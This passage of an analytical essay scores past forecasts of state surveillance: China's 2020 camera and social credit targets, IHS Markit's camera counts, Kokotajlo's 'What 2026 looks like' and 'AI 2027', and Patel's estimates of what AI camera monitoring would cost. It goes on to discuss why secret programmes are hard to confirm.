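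Alexander also reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, so anyone could soon get a cheap forecast on an obscure surveillance question. However, a forecast doesn't help to settle the question. For example, an AI could estimate the chance that China will link 90 percent of its public cameras by 2028, but nobody outside the Chinese government could find out whether China had done so.

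### China's targets for 2020

The clearest dated claims about surveillance are official Chinese targets, which have deadlines and often specific numbers. These targets aren't forecasts, since officials may set them to push their subordinates.

In May 2015, nine Chinese government bodies led by the National Development and Reform Commission issued a plan for public video surveillance. Under the plan, by 2020 cameras would cover all key public areas, all of those cameras would be linked, and 98 percent would be working.

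Local governments could meet the coverage target by choosing a convenient definition, as the town of Shishan did. In 2015, the year the plan came out, Beijing announced that it had met the target. The linking target was harder to meet through a convenient definition because it required agencies to share their video, and ChinaFile's research found the system still fragmented in 2020. No outsider has checked how many cameras worked in 2020. Humid summers have since damaged many cameras, so it is very unlikely that 98 percent work today.

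The State Council's 2014 plan for a social credit system also had a 2020 deadline. By then, China was to have the system's basic laws and standards, credit records covering the whole of society, and working rewards and punishments. "Credit" meant trustworthiness in general, and much of the plan concerned officials and businesses, such as companies that sold unsafe food.

People abroad turned the plan into a different prediction. US Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2018 that China's rulers aimed by 2020 to have an "Orwellian system" for controlling "virtually every facet of human life". Many news reports described a single score for every citizen.

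China introduced the punishments in its social credit system on schedule. In 2018, by its own count, the government blocked people on blacklists from buying air tickets 17.5 million times. The main blacklist names people who have disobeyed court judgments, typically by not repaying a debt. Legislation fell behind schedule, and the government published a draft of the national law only in November 2022. Some cities gave residents points (Rongcheng, on the east coast, started everyone with 1,000), but the schemes differed and never merged into a single national score.

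The Chinese government therefore achieved part of what it had planned, some of it late, but the version that frightened foreigners was wrong. The project still gave the government a serious power, because a blacklist can keep people off planes even without a score.

### Counting to a billion cameras

In December 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a forecast by the research firm IHS Markit that the world would have more than a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, up from about 770 million. The forecast is hard to check because nobody counts the world's cameras. Analysts estimate the total from sales and from guesses about how long cameras last. Articles that later gave a billion as a fact often relied on the forecast itself, so they aren't evidence that it came true.

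IHS Markit's older forecast of 626 million cameras in China by 2020 is easier to check, because the firm later published lower estimates. It estimated that China had 54 percent of the world's 770 million cameras in 2019, or about 416 million. If that share held, China would have had about 540 million by the end of 2021, which implies roughly 475 million in 2020. By that estimate, the older forecast was about a third too high.

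IHS Markit's estimate for 2018, 349 million cameras in China, was slightly ahead of the path to 626 million, so growth must have slowed afterwards. China took four years to reach 475 million cameras. At the growth rate the firm had expected, it would have taken just over three, so installation ran at about 78 percent of the forecast pace. All these figures come from one firm, which may have changed its methods over the period.

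### Kokotajlo's picture of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. The essay contains little about cameras, but it makes predictions for specific years about software that reads what people write.

In his scenario for 2024, large neural networks scan posts and memes for hate speech and a growing list of other things. The software that chooses what users see also tries to make them less likely to write something worth censoring in the next 48 hours. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions.

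In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo, who said he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda, which had spread less than he feared. The predicted split between left and right hadn't happened either, since plenty of left-wing users stayed on X after Elon Musk bought it. Kokotajlo suggested that steering political debate had become less fashionable among technology companies. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and use its automatic filters mainly for illegal material and serious violations of its rules.

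The essay's predictions were more accurate outside the West. Chinese companies use AI to delete banned posts within seconds. Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in March 2022, but it did so with an ordinary wartime ban and didn't need AI to move its citizens onto a separate internet. China's internet was already largely separate in 2021, so Kokotajlo deserves little credit for predicting that separation.

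His predictions about the technology itself held up best, and where he was wrong, he often underestimated how fast things would move. *Introducing AI 2027* points out that AI first beat humans at the negotiating game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and that American limits on chip exports to China also came in 2022, not 2024, as he had expected. He had also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and the real number is higher.

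He did not say what share of posts or users his propaganda claims covered, so people can still dispute whether they came true. One reader of the interview insisted that he had been right, because flattering chatbots and recommendation software influence people less visibly than propaganda does. That worry about chatbots may be fair, but if it counts as confirming his claims, it is hard to see what evidence would count against them.

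### Scoring a scenario by its speed

*AI 2027*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write, contains many more numerical predictions. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each one by how fast reality was moving compared with the story, rather than marking it right or wrong. A score of 1 means reality was exactly on pace, and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast.

They found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026 after more data came in. The result depends on the weighting. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 percent, while the median of the individual predictions was 84 percent. The scenario predicted that the best score on one programming test would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. Revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction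 for 2025.

*AI 2027* predicted that in late 2026 the Defense Department would begin to expand its direct contracts with the leading AI company for hacking, data analysis and research, though bureaucracy would slow it down. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, so the government moved faster here than the scenario predicted.

The scenario places the wiretapping of AI company staff in August 2027. If AI advances at 75 percent of the predicted pace, counting from publication in April 2025, the technology that prompts the wiretapping would arrive around May 2028. But a president can order wiretaps at any time, so the pace of AI research is a poor guide to when this might happen. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. AI Futures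 Project later moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Patel's figures are easier to test because they are prices. His estimate of $3 billion for reading every American camera in 2027 depends on a model that costs one cent per million tokens and works as well as the ten-cent model of March 2026. Anyone could compare the two models by running them on the same footage. Patel predicts only what the surveillance would cost, so his figures could all be correct even if no government carries it out.

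| Prediction | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: cameras cover 100% of key public areas | 2020 | Officials claimed success using their own definitions | Met on paper, impossible to confirm |
| China: all of those cameras linked | 2020 | Still fragmented | Missed |
| China: social credit laws, records and punishments | 2020 | Blacklists in use, national law only a draft in 2022 | Partly met |
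| Foreign press: one score for every Chinese citizen | 2020 | No national score | Wrong |
| IHS Markit: 626 million cameras in China | 2020 | About 475 million, from its later estimates | Too high |
| IHS Markit: a billion cameras worldwide | End of 2021 | No independent count | Plausible but unsettled |
| Brundage and colleagues: states automate surveillance to suppress dissent | About 2023 | Happened, but had already begun | Right, but too vague to score |
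| *What 2026 looks like*: AI reads and censors posts | 2024 | Routine in China, while Meta cut back in the United States | Partly right |
| *What 2026 looks like*: internet split into four territories | 2026 | China and Russia largely separate, no such split in the West | Mostly wrong |
| *AI 2027*: Pentagon expands direct AI contracts | Late 2026 | Agencies already used leading models | Happened early |
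| *AI 2027*: White House wiretaps AI company staff | August 2027 | | Pending |
| *AI 2027*: American government has a superintelligent surveillance system (hopeful ending) | 2029 | | Pending |
| Patel: all American cameras for $3 billion, then $300 million | 2027, 2028 | | Pending |
| Patel: open models can enable mass surveillance | Late 2027 to 2028 | | Pending |
| Patel: reading the cameras may cost less than remodelling the White House | 2030 | | Pending |

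### What ran early and what ran late

AI's abilities have mostly arrived sooner than forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

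The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they say something will happen in six months, it will probably take between six and 18 months. Amodei said in January 2026 that powerful AI might be one or two years away. Applying Todd's rule loosely to that remark gives a range from 2027 to 2032.

But forecasters haven't always been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts on most tests were fairly close. For example, the forecasters expected 40 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7. The big exception was a hacking test, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. That error is the more worrying one for surveillance, because Amodei's scenario begins with AI breaking into computers.

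It is too early to judge Patel's price predictions, since the first deadline is in 2027. China installed cameras at about three-quarters of the forecast speed, and linking them fell even further behind schedule. The United States has had similar trouble linking records. For example, the IRS could match only a small fraction of the addresses that ICE wanted.

Political use doesn't fit a single pattern. Kokotajlo expected too much AI propaganda in the West, but was too slow about the Pentagon.

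### Whether the same error applies to deployment

Todd's figures suggest that forecasters may not underestimate AI surveillance by as much as they underestimate AI's abilities, because the errors are smaller for predictions about AI's use and effects outside the laboratory. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on the hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026, but by September it had scored 94 percent, almost three times as much. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent, about 1.4 times as much. They also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

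Government surveillance is even further removed from laboratory research. An AI company can improve a model without outside permission, but a police force needs a budget, a supplier, a legal basis and the cooperation of agencies that are reluctant to share their records. The Chinese results fit this explanation, but a handful of predictions, mostly about one country, is weak evidence for a general rule.

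The rule should also become less reliable as more surveillance depends on software. IHS Markit's forecast was about hardware that had to be installed, whereas Hong Kong's police already had their cameras when they switched on facial recognition in November 2026. A better model can go into use within weeks where the cameras and legal powers already exist, so people who underestimate AI will also underestimate surveillance there. But forecasts based on AI progress alone will probably be too early if governments still have to connect databases or pass laws.

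An emergency can remove many of these delays. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo agreed that regulation, lobbying and people's slowness to adopt technology would delay an economy run by robots "enormously", and said this was why the change took as long as a year in *AI 2027*. He bases that timing on wartime production. American car factories switched to making bombers in the Second World War, and he guesses that Ukraine went from making a few hundred drones a year to several million.

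Hangzhou introduced its pandemic health code in February 2020, and within weeks about 200 Chinese cities were using such codes to decide who could move around. Budget problems and rivalry between agencies persisted, and local versions often failed to recognise one another, but these problems no longer stopped the system from operating. The slow linking of China's cameras would have made such a rapid rollout seem impossible. Bostrom expects governments to build drastic surveillance after a catastrophe, so the health codes may be a better guide to his scenario than the camera targets.

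### Remembered alarms and secret programmes

Any list of past predictions leaves out the forgotten ones. Alarming forecasts get more attention than dull ones, and still more if they come true. Kokotajlo's essay is famous partly because so much of it was right. If 50 people had written such essays, each with a 4 percent chance of being mostly right by luck, we would expect about two to succeed that way. Luck probably isn't the main explanation for his accuracy, since he gave reasons for each step, but one good essay isn't enough to rule it out.

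In 2021 he challenged anyone who later mocked his errors to produce a scenario they had written that year, with as much detail and fewer mistakes. That comparison is fair, and for surveillance it should include people who predicted that little would change. They may have done quite well on many questions about Western democracies, but hardly anyone collects their predictions.

A list of predictions also leaves out whatever nobody predicted. Even if every forecast in the table were correct, the table would still omit two of the most important developments of the period: health codes and a private company that photographs American cars billions of times a month.

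Predictions about surveillance tend to be easiest to check in the countries that limit it most. London's police publish figures on their false alerts, for example, while no comparable figures exist for Xinjiang. A record that includes only checkable predictions will therefore make surveillance look more modest and better regulated than it is.

Secrecy makes some verdicts unreliable even in democracies. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI propaganda might be negligible, or might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising it, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. A lack of reports is weaker evidence that a programme doesn't exist if the programme would be easy to hide. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a government has a certain programme. If it were a network of street cameras, which the public would notice 95 percent of the time,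 hearing nothing would reduce that chance to about 2 percent. If it were software searching stored messages, with only a 20 percent chance of having leaked by now, hearing nothing would reduce it only to about 26 percent.

The NSA's collection of American phone records shows how long it can take to confirm a prediction about secret surveillance. The agency began collecting the records in bulk in late 2001 and, from 2006, did so under secret court orders. *USA Today* described the collection in May 2006, but two of the phone companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it couldn't confirm their role. Someone who predicted in 2000 that the government would soon record most Americans' calling habits would have been right within a few years, but couldn't have proved it until Edward Snowden leaked one of the court orders in June 2013.
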